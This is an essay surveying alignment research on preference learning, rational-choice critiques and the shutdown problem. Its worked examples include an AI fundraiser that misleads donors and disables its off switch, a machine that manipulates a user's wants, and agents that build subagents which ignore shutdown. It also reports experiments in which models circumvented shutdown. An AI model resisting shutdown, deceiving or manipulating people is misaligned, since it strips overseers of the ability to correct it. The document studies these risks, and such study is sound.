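The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made a well-known case for studying ideal agents before building real ones. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue that tests alone are not enough reason to trust a smarter-than-human machine. They cite an experiment in which a search program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio to amplify signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this trick if the researchers had simulated only the parts of the board that seemed relevant. A more intelligent machine might find stranger tricks, and might do so after testing had ended.

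Soares and Fallenstein therefore want a precise statement of the problem a system is meant to solve and an explanation of why the system solves it. The explanation must wait until such systems exist, but theorists can work on the statement now. Their example is computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from a position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers who understand the ideal player know what their shortcuts approximate.

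In decision theory, an agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility. Soares and Fallenstein explain that this does not fully specify intelligence, because it leaves open which possible worlds the agent should consider, how likely each one is, and how to score them. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence scores an agent by the rewards it observes, so a high-scoring agent may well be one that seizes control of its own inputs. Designers might instead want as much diamond as possible, and define diamond as a certain arrangement of atoms. If the agent then comes to model the world with quantum physics, it has to locate the atoms in that model before it can count any diamond.

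The rule also requires the agent to know what would happen if it chose differently. Suppose two identical copies of a program must each decide whether to cooperate with the other or betray it. Each copy does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Neither copy can affect the other, so standard causal reasoning recommends betrayal. But the copies always make the same choice, so a program that cooperates gets the better result. A full theory would have to specify what else changes when we imagine a program giving a different output. That is harder if the second program is written in another language, or matches the first only 98% of the time.

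MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers on problems like these. In *New paper* (2016), MIRI announced that it would spend about half of its research time on a second agenda, on how to align machine-learning systems.

Studying ideal agents can be useful even if real AI does not maximise expected utility, just as Shannon's chess game tree is useful even though no program searches all of it. But the analogy is weaker for trained systems, because programmers designed their chess shortcuts to approximate the full search, while nobody designs a language model to approximate an ideal agent.

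### Learning what a person wants

An AI that serves someone has to know what she wants, and she probably can't write it down as a utility function. Inverse reinforcement learning is an attempt to infer it from her behaviour by finding the reward she is maximising, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds behaviour that earns it.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out two flaws in giving a robot the reward it infers from watching a person. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might learn to want coffee itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's goal to get her what she wants. Second, the method assumes she acts as efficiently as she would alone. If she wanted to teach the robot, she might take the time to explain each step, show it where the spare coffee is, and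 let it try for itself.

Their alternative is a kind of assistance game, in which a human and a robot share a reward that only the human knows. At each step both receive

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are their actions, and θ stands for what the human wants. She knows θ, but the robot has only a probability for each value it might take. Nobody has to tell her to teach or the robot to learn, because both benefit if it finds out what she wants.

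In one of their examples, a person needs office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two items while a robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, and the robot initially considers every value equally likely. If she acts as she would alone, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot infers that θ is between 0.5 and 1, so it makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 in her own work and gains 3.2 from the robot's.

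Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning games, demonstrating a task as an expert would do it alone is not always the human's best strategy. The robot's uncertainty about the human's reward parameters, θ, can also give it a reason to defer to her. The off-switch game applies this idea to shutdown.

The best solution to the game assumes that the human and the robot coordinated perfectly in advance, which real people have not done. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares two ways the robot can be wrong about whether the human is teaching. It proves that, in any game where the two share a payoff, a robot that takes a teacher's actions at face value does better than one that looks for lessons in the actions of someone who isn't teaching. A designer who is unsure how people will behave therefore has some reason to build the more literal robot.

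People also make mistakes. The usual way to allow for this is to assume noisy rationality, which means that people choose better options more often but not always. In the most common version, the probability of choosing an option c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)]),

where E[U(c)] is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the best one. Suppose a commuter's utility is 2 for the train and 1 for the bus. If β is 1, she takes the train with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and if β is 3, she takes the train 95% of the time.

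Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, uses the same kind of formula. People compare pairs of answers, and a program called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will pick. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. What the chatbot learns about people's wants therefore depends on a model that treats people as imperfectly rational.

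### Penalising inconsistency

Andrews would apply the theory of rational choice to the AI itself. Because his tests need no correct answers, developers could generate large numbers of artificial problems and penalise the model during training whenever its answers conflict. He proposes three penalties, based on theorems that give exactly when the answers fit some set of probabilities, some utility function, or both.

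The penalty on beliefs is the largest profit that a bookmaker could guarantee himself, with a cap on the size of his bets. If the cap is one $1 ticket in total, the woman who was 60% confident of rain and 60% confident of no rain would pay a total of 60 cents for half a ticket on each outcome. The bookmaker has to pay out 50 cents whatever the weather, so he makes 10 cents and the penalty is 0.1. For purchases, the penalty is 1 minus Afriat's index, so the shopper with an index of 0.8 would get a penalty of 0.2. The index can miss a contradiction when two baskets cost exactly the same, but Andrews proves that choosing the prices at random avoids this.

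A model could pass both tests and still make choices that don't fit its beliefs. Suppose it can buy tickets that pay $1 if it rains and tickets that pay $1 if it stays dry. With $3 to spend, it buys four rain tickets at 60 cents each and two dry-weather tickets at 30 cents each. If an extra dollar is never worth more to it than the previous one, this makes sense only if it thinks rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather. Then the prices swap, and it has $15 to spend. It buys ten rain tickets and twenty dry-weather tickets, which makes sense only if it thinks dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain. Afriat's test finds no contradiction, because the model could not have afforded the larger basket with $3. The third penalty, which Andrews builds on a theorem by the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, would detect the inconsistency.

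Andrews has not trained a model this way, but he cites work that makes the proposal plausible. For example, Chandak and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model on the results of real forecasts made its forecasts more consistent with one another, even though the training did not reward consistency.

His main caveat is that consistency is not enough. A model that satisfies every axiom acts on definite beliefs and a definite utility function, but "both could be terrible". He intends the penalties to supplement other training and evaluation. He also suggests developers could use weaker axioms, such as ones that let a model prefer known risks to unknown ones.

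The penalties on choices reach zero only when a complete ranking fits everything the model chose, so they could also remove preferential gaps that a designer wanted to keep. And if Grace is right that removing inconsistencies makes a system pursue its existing aims more effectively, a model with bad aims would become more dangerous as its penalty fell.

### The same behaviour from opposite values

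Any method that infers values from behaviour has to assume something about how well people act on their values. Suppose a man wants to practise the guitar but watches television on 27 evenings out of 30. With β set to 1, the noisy-rationality formula implies that he values an evening of television 2.2 units (the natural logarithm of 27/3) more than an evening of practice. If he continues like this for a year, the extra data will reduce the uncertainty around this mistaken estimate without correcting it.

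Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider whether a machine could learn people's errors and their values together. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all of her skill and all of her biases. Her behaviour in every possible situation is the policy

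π = p(R).

Even a machine that knows π completely, and so can predict everything she does, still has to split it into p and R.

Their example is a poker player named Alice, who holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Her opponent, Bob, has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. Perhaps she wants to win money and judged from the cards that she is ahead. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation, but calling is rational under either one.

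Someone who knew Alice might settle the question by watching her in other situations, such as a game in which she could see Bob's cards, but they would already be assuming a lot about how people think. Armstrong and Mindermann show that without such assumptions, no amount of observation is enough. If p and R fit someone's behaviour, so does the opposite reward combined with a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The commuter, for example, takes the train 73% of the time if her utilities are 2 for the train and 1 for the bus and β is 1. She does the same if the utilities are swapped and β is −1, which means she tends to choose what she likes less.

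Occam's razor does not rule out such explanations. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length of a description, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. Some other absurd explanations are probably simpler than the sensible one. One is that Alice wants nothing and just follows π. Another is that she gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she does, as in the utility function that Shah used for his twitching robot. A third is that she hates everything she does and always picks the worst option.

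Each of these absurd explanations needs little more than a description of π. A sensible explanation also has to specify how strong every bias is, including why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If this takes an extra 1,000 bits, and each bit halves an explanation's weight, the absurd explanations each get 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much weight as the sensible one.

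Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim about extra complexity as a conjecture. Their evidence is that people disagree about what counts as irrational, across cultures and even with their earlier selves. The claim also depends on measuring simplicity in a reasonable programming language. Their point about reversed values is firmer, and it is enough to show that simplicity alone can't separate what people want from the mistakes they make.

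They propose adding "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People infer one another's wishes every day and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. A machine might also look at how a person reaches her decisions. If we could see that Alice estimated her chances from the cards and called because her chances were good, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But this works only if we can tell which parts of her brain represent the cards and winning.

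Inferring the right values would not remove every danger. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine serving an irrational person could often satisfy her values better by taking decisions away from her. It might also change what she wants. Suppose it is 99% sure of her real values, and satisfying them is worth 10. Manipulating her into wanting something easier to satisfy would be worth only 9.95 by those values. But the machine gives a 1% chance to the theory that she truly values whatever she is made to want, and under that theory manipulation is worth 100. The expected value of manipulation is 0.99 × 9.95 + 0.01 × 100, or about 10.85, so the machine manipulates her.

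### Preferences and the reasons behind them

Armstrong and Mindermann's result leaves open whether a machine could find a person's utility function with the right assumptions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a utility function is the right thing to look for. They criticise rational choice as a description of people, as a norm, and as a target for AI, with separate arguments for each.

Their objection to the description goes beyond the fact that people make systematic mistakes. Most methods of learning rewards assume that the value of a course of action is a sum of rewards for each moment:

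U = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T).

This makes it hard to express the value of keeping a promise, because whether someone keeps a promise today depends on what she said last week. The formula can handle promises only if the description of today's state includes a record of them. The formula also cannot represent preferential gaps.

A more basic problem is that a preference doesn't include the reasons behind it. Suppose two people prefer the same film, one because it is funny and the other because it is short. A machine that knows only their preference can't tell which film to suggest to each of them next. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in stages. In their model, a person evaluates the options by several standards, such as beauty or health, weighs those standards against one another where she can, and acts on the resulting ranking, which may be incomplete.

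They argue that expected utility theory is too demanding as a norm and also leaves out too much. Petersen proved that agents with gaps in their preferences can avoid exploitation. For many utility functions, no fast program can make fully coherent choices. The theory also gives no guidance on which preferences are acceptable, such as how much weight to give animals' lives.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that a complete ranking is risky in a general-purpose assistant. Suppose an assistant earns 1 for each easy request it fulfils and 0.4 for each hard one, and ranks outcomes by its total across all conversations. It would then have a reason to steer its user towards easy requests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose an assistant that ranks outcomes only within a fixed sequence of requests and has preferential gaps between different sequences. It would try to do each task well without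 preferring to be given one task over another. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to build such an assistant at scale.

One objection to aligning AI with people's preferences is that preferences change, and not always for good reasons. Someone who has lived under oppression for years may stop wanting what she can't have. An AI that serves her present wishes would take advantage of this, while one that serves the wishes she would have in better conditions needs a standard for "better." The AI may also cause the change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI. A developer who measures only how well an AI satisfies users' expressed preferences therefore can't tell whether the AI respects their choices or shapes what they want.

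Serving many people adds the problem of combining their preferences. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that some alignment researchers have used as a guide. Suppose that everyone, including the AI, satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, that all the people share the same beliefs, and that the AI prefers one option to another whenever everybody does. Then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

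U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ.

The difficulty is choosing how much weight to give each person's utilities. Suppose a town can build a park or a library. Ann's utilities are 1 for the park and 0 for the library, and Ben's are 0 for the park and 0.8 for the library. With equal weights, the park wins by 1 to 0.8. But utilities of 0 and 1.6 would represent Ben's preferences just as well, and with those the library wins by 1.6 to 1. Someone has to decide how Ben's gain compares with Ann's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that utility theory alone can't justify that decision. They add that no company has the incentives to build an AI that serves all of humanity impartially, and that trying to do so could concentrate enormous power.

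### Norms for particular roles

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards appropriate to its role instead of with preferences. The people the system affects would negotiate these standards. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, who admits when she is unsure what her employer wants, doesn't pretend to know the answer to a hard choice, and refuses to help harm other people. Preferences would still be evidence of what people value, but satisfying them would no longer define success.

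Negotiated rules would not always follow the majority. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that copies published short stories. A method that counted their answers equally would allow it, but negotiated rules might give the writers a veto.

One attraction of this proposal is that it partly describes what developers already do. The people who compare answers for RLHF usually judge which one is more helpful or less harmful, not which one they would enjoy. Their choices therefore teach the model a standard, even though developers call them preferences. But this also makes the two approaches more alike, because a developer can adopt the norms of a good assistant as the target and still train an AI by maximising a score for following them. The AI may then learn to please whoever gives the score, as it might with any other reward.

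People also disagree about norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that it should be easier to agree on rules for one kind of AI than on a ranking of every possible outcome, and that people can use separate systems where the effects on others are small. This reply is convincing for homework tutors and travel planners, but less so for systems that could seriously harm outsiders, where agreement matters most and the parties may have strong reasons to refuse it.

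Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how widely researchers share the assumptions that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise. They read 94 papers on value alignment and answered the same set of questions about each:

| Finding | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Treats values as measurable | 90% |
| Uses utility maximisation, openly or implicitly | 87% |
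| Treats preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% |
| Does not define or describe values | 79% |

In addition, 91% of the papers did not identify a group of people whose values the AI should follow.

The way the papers were chosen made some of these results likely. Smart and colleagues started from four influential papers, mostly about training AI with human feedback, and selected from the works that cited them between 2016 and 2024. They acknowledge that the figure for utility maximisation is unsurprising, since it is built into RLHF. The results therefore describe one large branch of the field. The readers who classified the papers were also more consistent on some questions than others. Pairs of readers agreed 84% of the time about whether a paper used utility maximisation, but only 51% of the time about whether it treated values as fixed or changing.

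A researcher can also train an AI to maximise a score without believing that people maximise anything. The stronger criticism is that most of these papers don't define the values that AI is supposed to learn. Smart and colleagues recommend drawing on anthropology, which studies values as part of life in particular communities, but they don't turn this into a method for training AI.

The paper also questions whether Mazeika and colleagues' finding of coherent preferences in large models is surprising, given that developers train models with methods based on rational choice. But the connection is less direct than that, because RLHF rewards individual answers to users' requests. Rewarding a helpful answer doesn't obviously teach a model to rank unrelated things consistently, such as a pet parrot and property rights for AIs.

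### Richer utilities and better models of error

Defenders of the rational-agent model can accept many of these criticisms and change the model's details. A utility function over whole histories can represent a promise, even if a sum of momentary rewards can't. If a person has incommensurable values, an AI could keep a separate score for each. Suppose someone is choosing a country to emigrate to, and one scores 9 for political freedom and 3 for material security, while another scores 4 and 8. The AI could report that neither is better overall, but still recommend a third country that scores 9 and 8.

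These repairs have drawbacks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the more freedom a utility function has, the less we can learn about it from behaviour, which is the problem Shah raised about utilities over whole histories. Keeping separate scores avoids forcing a trade-off between values, but it gives up Completeness and so departs from the standard rational-agent model. Some researchers have argued that maximising a reward is enough to capture all human preferences. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues note in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) that newer work disputes this for some formal definitions of reward.

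A second reply is to model human error better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves recommend resource-rational analysis, which assumes that people make good use of limited time and attention. Suppose a chess player with three seconds per move loses her queen. A machine that assumes she had unlimited time might conclude that she wanted to lose it, while one that accounts for the time limit would conclude that she missed the threat. The second machine would also give more weight to decisions she made after long thought. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) similarly studies a version of the shared-reward problem in which the robot's human partner may act suboptimally.

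Assuming that people use their limited resources well may be the most promising answer to Armstrong and Mindermann, because such people are very unlikely to systematically pursue the opposite of what they want. But it doesn't refute their theorem, because this is exactly the kind of normative assumption they say a machine needs, and behaviour alone could not have established it. The assumption can also be wrong, and they warn that a machine with a mistaken model of people may make disastrous decisions with great confidence.

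A third reply is that the machine should remain uncertain about which utility function is correct, as the robot does in an assistance game. Soares and Fallenstein argue that if the machine updates its beliefs about human values by a fixed but flawed method, it still has a reason to resist anyone who tries to change that method. For example, if its designers left out every utility function that gives weight to privacy, no evidence could teach it that people value privacy, and it would regard a correction as a mistake.

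Utilities can also help researchers analyse the danger of getting values slightly wrong. Cross and colleagues imagine an AI that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. In the last column below, the AI's value for one of the four possible outcomes is mistaken.

| Outcome | Value to people | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
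| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

We can model the AI's power by applying the formula for noisy rationality to the AI, with a number k in place of β. If all four outcomes are equally likely when k is 0, the chance of a crash rises from 25% at that point to 31% when k is 1 and 70% when k is 10. Greater power makes the result worse for people, even though the AI agrees with them about three of the four outcomes.

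Cross and colleagues prove that an AI allowed to be wrong about even one outcome can have a catastrophic utility function. The proof assumes a finite world where people regard no outcome as perfect and don't value all outcomes equally. Such a function could pass the developers' check, though the proof doesn't show that training is likely to produce one. An approximation of human values can therefore be good enough to predict someone's commute and still be unsafe for a powerful machine to maximise. Cross and colleagues suggest limiting how hard the machine optimises, for instance with a quantiliser, which chooses from a top fraction of the available actions instead of always taking the one it ranks highest.

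## Why utility maximisers may resist shutdown

People can limit the damage from a machine with slightly wrong values if they can switch it off. But a machine that maximises expected utility usually has a reason to stop them, because it can do more to achieve almost any goal while it is running, as the thesis of instrumental convergence implies.

Suppose a charity uses an AI fundraiser whose utility is the money it raises, in thousands of dollars. The AI has begun to mislead donors, and it estimates a 30% chance that the staff will switch it off tomorrow. It could disable the switch at a cost of $5,000, which would cut that chance to 1%.

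| | Utility if shutdown comes tomorrow | Utility if it runs all year | Chance of shutdown tomorrow | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 10 | 110 | 30% | 80 |
| Disable the switch | 5 | 105 | 1% | 104 |

The fundraiser disables the switch, and would do so at any cost below 29. Telling it that the staff object to misleading donors would not help, because its utility function counts only the money.

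### Requirements for a corrigible agent

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. A corrigible AI lets them alter it or switch it off, does not deceive them, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and keeps these habits in any new system it builds. The paper concentrates on a small part of this problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The programmers have one utility function for normal work, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down, U_S. They want to combine the two so that the agent will:

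- shut down when someone presses the button
- not try to prevent a press
- not try to cause a press
- build other agents only if those agents also obey the button
- otherwise maximise U_N.

Soares and colleagues don't think it's enough to penalise the agent for deception or for blocking the shutdown button. They argue that the agent would still have a reason to search for tricks the penalties don't cover, and they think it unwise to run a search that would harm people if it succeeded.

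Another simple approach is to give the agent a fixed utility for shutting down on request, but the right figure is hard to find. If the fundraiser gets less than about 93 for shutting down, it will still pay 5 to disable the switch. If it gets more than about 110, it will pay 5 to make a press 99% likely, if it has that option. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might do harm on purpose so that people would press it. The safe range gets narrower as interference gets cheaper, and it moves whenever the agent's prospects change, for example if a rich donor promises a gift next month.

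Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, had devised a technique called utility indifference that adjusts the figure automatically. In the version that the paper analyses,

U = U_N if nobody presses the button, and U_S + f if somebody does,

where f = E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press].

The agent calculates f separately for each action it considers, so for any action it expects the same utility whether or not somebody presses the button. The fundraiser expects 110 from leaving the switch alone and 105 from disabling it, so it leaves the switch alone. Once somebody has pressed the button, the agent can no longer change f, so it follows U_S and shuts down.

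The drawback is that until then the agent acts as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose the fundraiser writes a second program to telephone donors, and making this program obey the button would cost 1. The fundraiser expects 109 from an obedient program and 110 from a disobedient one, so it writes the disobedient one. The programmers can't prevent this by adding a penalty to U_S for leaving the program running, because f cancels the penalty out.

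The agent also has a reason to arrange for its shutdown button to be pressed after bad news. In the paper's example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, an unpressed button then guarantees heads, so it expects 10. Similarly, it would want to stop people from switching it off after good news.

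Soares and colleagues think that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might prevent the trick with the coin. They see no easy way to make the agent care whether the programs it builds obey the button, and suggest that a solution may require abandoning utility maximisation.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to solve the problem within the rational-agent model. In their 2017 off-switch game, a robot serves a human but is unsure of her preferences. It can act, do nothing, or propose an action and let her decide.

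*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the game with an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Alice has an AI assistant, Rob, which could book her an expensive hotel. As far as Rob can tell, her utility from the hotel is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking is therefore worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob asks her first, there is a 60% chance that she will approve, and then the hotel is worth 30 on average. Asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, so Rob asks.

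Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human approves an action exactly when it is good for her, deferring to her is never worse than the robot's other options. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for her.

The advantage of asking gets smaller as the robot becomes more confident. If Rob thinks Alice's utility lies between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But Rob might mishear Alice, or she might be lying or deceiving herself about what she wants. If the answer he hears is wrong with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob does better to book without asking once ε is above about 1.2%. In the original example, where Rob was much less sure, ε would have to be above 31%.

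Ignoring Alice may be reasonable if Rob has good grounds for his confidence. But the game was attractive because it seemed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly. Neth points out that they would instead have to specify the robot's initial beliefs about those preferences correctly, which is presumably just as hard.

A robot might also not want the information. The usual proof that free information never hurts assumes that the robot maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. A robot that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can sometimes prefer not to learn more. A robot that allows for its own mistakes in updating may sometimes be rational in refusing free information. The guarantee that the robot will defer therefore depends on it fitting the rational-agent model very closely.

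*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains a related objection from MIRI. In its example, an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and is unsure only what that colour is. The AI might ask people about the colour, but it would expect no benefit from letting them veto the paperclips.

### Three theorems about the button

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) looks for the assumptions that produce the conflict, so that designers can try to build agents that violate one of them. He considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. His first theorem assumes conditions weaker than expected utility maximisation, such as transitive preferences, thinking at least one step ahead, and not caring about interference with the button for its own sake. It shows that an agent that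 prefers to stay on will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers to shut down will try to cause one.

The second theorem adds Completeness and suggests that useful agents will usually have one of these preferences. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it prefers whichever of two equally long lives has more facts. Its life can be short or long, with 0 to 5 facts discovered in either case, so there are 36 pairs of one short and one long life. If its preferences are complete and transitive, each short life can tie with at most one long life, because a single extra fact breaks a tie. At most six pairs are therefore ties, and in the other 30 or more the agent prefers one life to the other.

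The third theorem concerns patience. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and thinks a day without discoveries is exactly as good as a day switched off. It will then give up today's 50 facts if that lets it avoid shutdown and discover 101 tomorrow. More patient agents will give up more to stay on. But an agent needs patience to be useful on long projects.

Developers could try to train an AI to dislike interfering with its shutdown button. Thornley doubts that this would be reliable, because the AI might learn to avoid only the particular tricks that developers penalised. It might still build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one.

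Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. His dog would rather eat the disgusting things it picks up, but it drops them when told to. An urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will also dislike disobeying them. So the theorem doesn't show that an AI would resist shutdown in a catastrophe unless we also assume that the AI is badly confused or cares little about people. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the theorem as a forecast, but it is less reassuring to a designer, who needs the off switch most when training has produced an AI that cares little about people.

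Thorstad also finds the experimental evidence weak. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown 88–95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models always allowed shutdown when a strongly worded instruction told them to and explained how. The models may have been trying to finish their task, without any general preference for staying on.

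### Gaps between lives of different lengths

Thornley proposes giving up Completeness in one place. The agent has ordinary preferences between lives of the same length, measured as the time until shutdown, but a preferential gap between any two lives of different lengths, however good or bad they are. Thornley takes preferring an option to mean reliably choosing it, so an agent that lacks a preference between two options picks one at random.

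An agent that chose at random whether to obey its off switch would be no use. But a competent agent in the real world is never certain when shutdown will come. Each of its options carries some chance of a short life and some chance of a long one, and interfering with the switch only changes those chances. The argument that it will leave the switch alone has three steps:

1. The agent has no preference between a short life and a long one.
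2. A competent agent doesn't pay to make one outcome more likely than another if it has no preference between them. The student with a gap between medicine and music might let a coin decide, but she wouldn't pay a dollar to bias the coin.
3. So if interfering with the switch would leave the agent worse off in a short life and in a long one, it won't interfere.

In the fundraiser's table, a maximiser prefers 104 to 80. An agent with Thornley's gaps compares the amounts within each column. Allowing shutdown gives 10 rather than 5 if shutdown comes tomorrow, and 110 rather than 105 if it doesn't, so the agent allows it whatever the probabilities.

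Many useful choices are better if shutdown comes at one time and worse if it comes at another. A mailing campaign might leave the fundraising agent with 5 if shutdown comes tomorrow but 130 if the agent operates all year. Thornley proposes further conditions under which the agent adds up its utilities for each length of time it might operate, ignoring how likely each length is. The campaign then scores 135, doing nothing scores 120 and disabling the switch scores 110, so the agent chooses the campaign. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) explains that such an agent behaves roughly like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when shutdown comes. Petersen proved that the gaps in its preferences need not make it exploitable.

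### Training agents to be neutral

To create the gaps, researchers reward an agent less for repeating the same length of life. The agent attempts the same task many times, and its reward for collecting a coin on attempt i is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where c is the coin's value, m is the most the agent could have collected in a life of that length, k is the number of possible lengths, a is the number of earlier attempts with the same length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

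For example, suppose λ is 0.9, there are two possible lengths, and the agent has chosen the long life twice. On its third attempt, collecting everything available earns 0.9 in a long life and about 1.11 in a short one. The agent can't observe or remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate. Its best policy is to choose a length at random each time and then collect as much as it can.

Thornley et al. first showed that this works for simple agents moving around a grid, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. Cullen and colleagues then tested more sophisticated agents on grids they had not seen in training, each with a button that delayed shutdown. Agents with an ordinary reward almost always chose the same length of life on a given grid. Agents with the new reward varied their choice, scoring about 0.75 on a measure of randomness where an even split scores 1. They also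 collected more of the coins available in the length of life they chose, by 11% or 18% depending on the training algorithm. The team suspects that choosing at random stopped these agents from memorising the training grids.

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* trained two small language models on multiple-choice questions in which each option fixed how long the model would run before shutdown. It then tested them on questions where that length was uncertain. In these questions, a model could make a longer run more likely by accepting a lower score for each possible length, and doing so raised its expected score.

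| | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Questions where paying was the likeliest answer | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The training therefore affected answers to a kind of question it had not included. But a fully neutral model would never pay, and Qwen still gave paying a 30% probability on average. Llama also seems to have learned a cruder lesson, because it became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score for every length. Answers to short hypothetical questions are also weak evidence of what a capable agent would do with real access to its off switch.

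### Competence, stability and subagents

Thorstad argues that the neutrality that makes agents safe also makes them perform poorly. Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short life, or delay shutdown and collect one worth 4. An ordinary agent gets 4 every time, while a neutral one chooses each length half the time and averages 3. If the second coin is worth 100, the neutral agent averages 51. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness gives both agents a perfect score, because it counts only how well they did for the length they chose. They acknowledge this and plan to test Thornley's claim that neutral agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense when lengths are uncertain.

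Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a man who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail, but forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. The fundraiser could make the same mistake and commit a fraud that would bring in slightly more money in both columns of the table, even if the fraud made shutdown almost certain. Thornley accepts that neutral agents can be reckless in this way, but points out that people could switch the agent off and retrain it. He also argues that a neutral agent would protect itself from other kinds of harm. For example, a delivery robot would avoid traffic, because only a shutdown signal ends a life in his sense, and a collision would just make the robot worse at its job until the signal came.

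It is less clear whether the gaps would last. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that training an AI to keep them in all circumstances may be as hard as giving it the right values. Thornley expects it to be easier, because a life's length is simple to observe and reward, whereas human values are complicated. But the agents with an ordinary reward learned to choose one length almost every time. If a company trained a neutral model further on ordinary tasks where longer lives earn more reward, the model might learn to prefer longer lives.

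Subagents remain a problem, as they were for utility indifference. In a discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Thornley's side concedes that a neutral agent would build helpers if they were useful enough in lives of every length, and that its preferences don't guarantee the helpers would obey an off switch. But the agent's easiest way to make a helper is to copy itself, and a copy would be neutral too. A neutral agent also wouldn't spend resources hiding its helpers to delay shutdown, so people would have a better chance of noticing them.

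### Coherence as a cost

A designer can want coherence in some of an AI's preferences but not in others. The fundraiser needs consistent preferences between lives of the same length, or it will waste the charity's money. Completing its ranking by adding preferences between lives of different lengths would usually give it a reason to interfere with its off switch. Andrews's penalties for inconsistency could have this effect.

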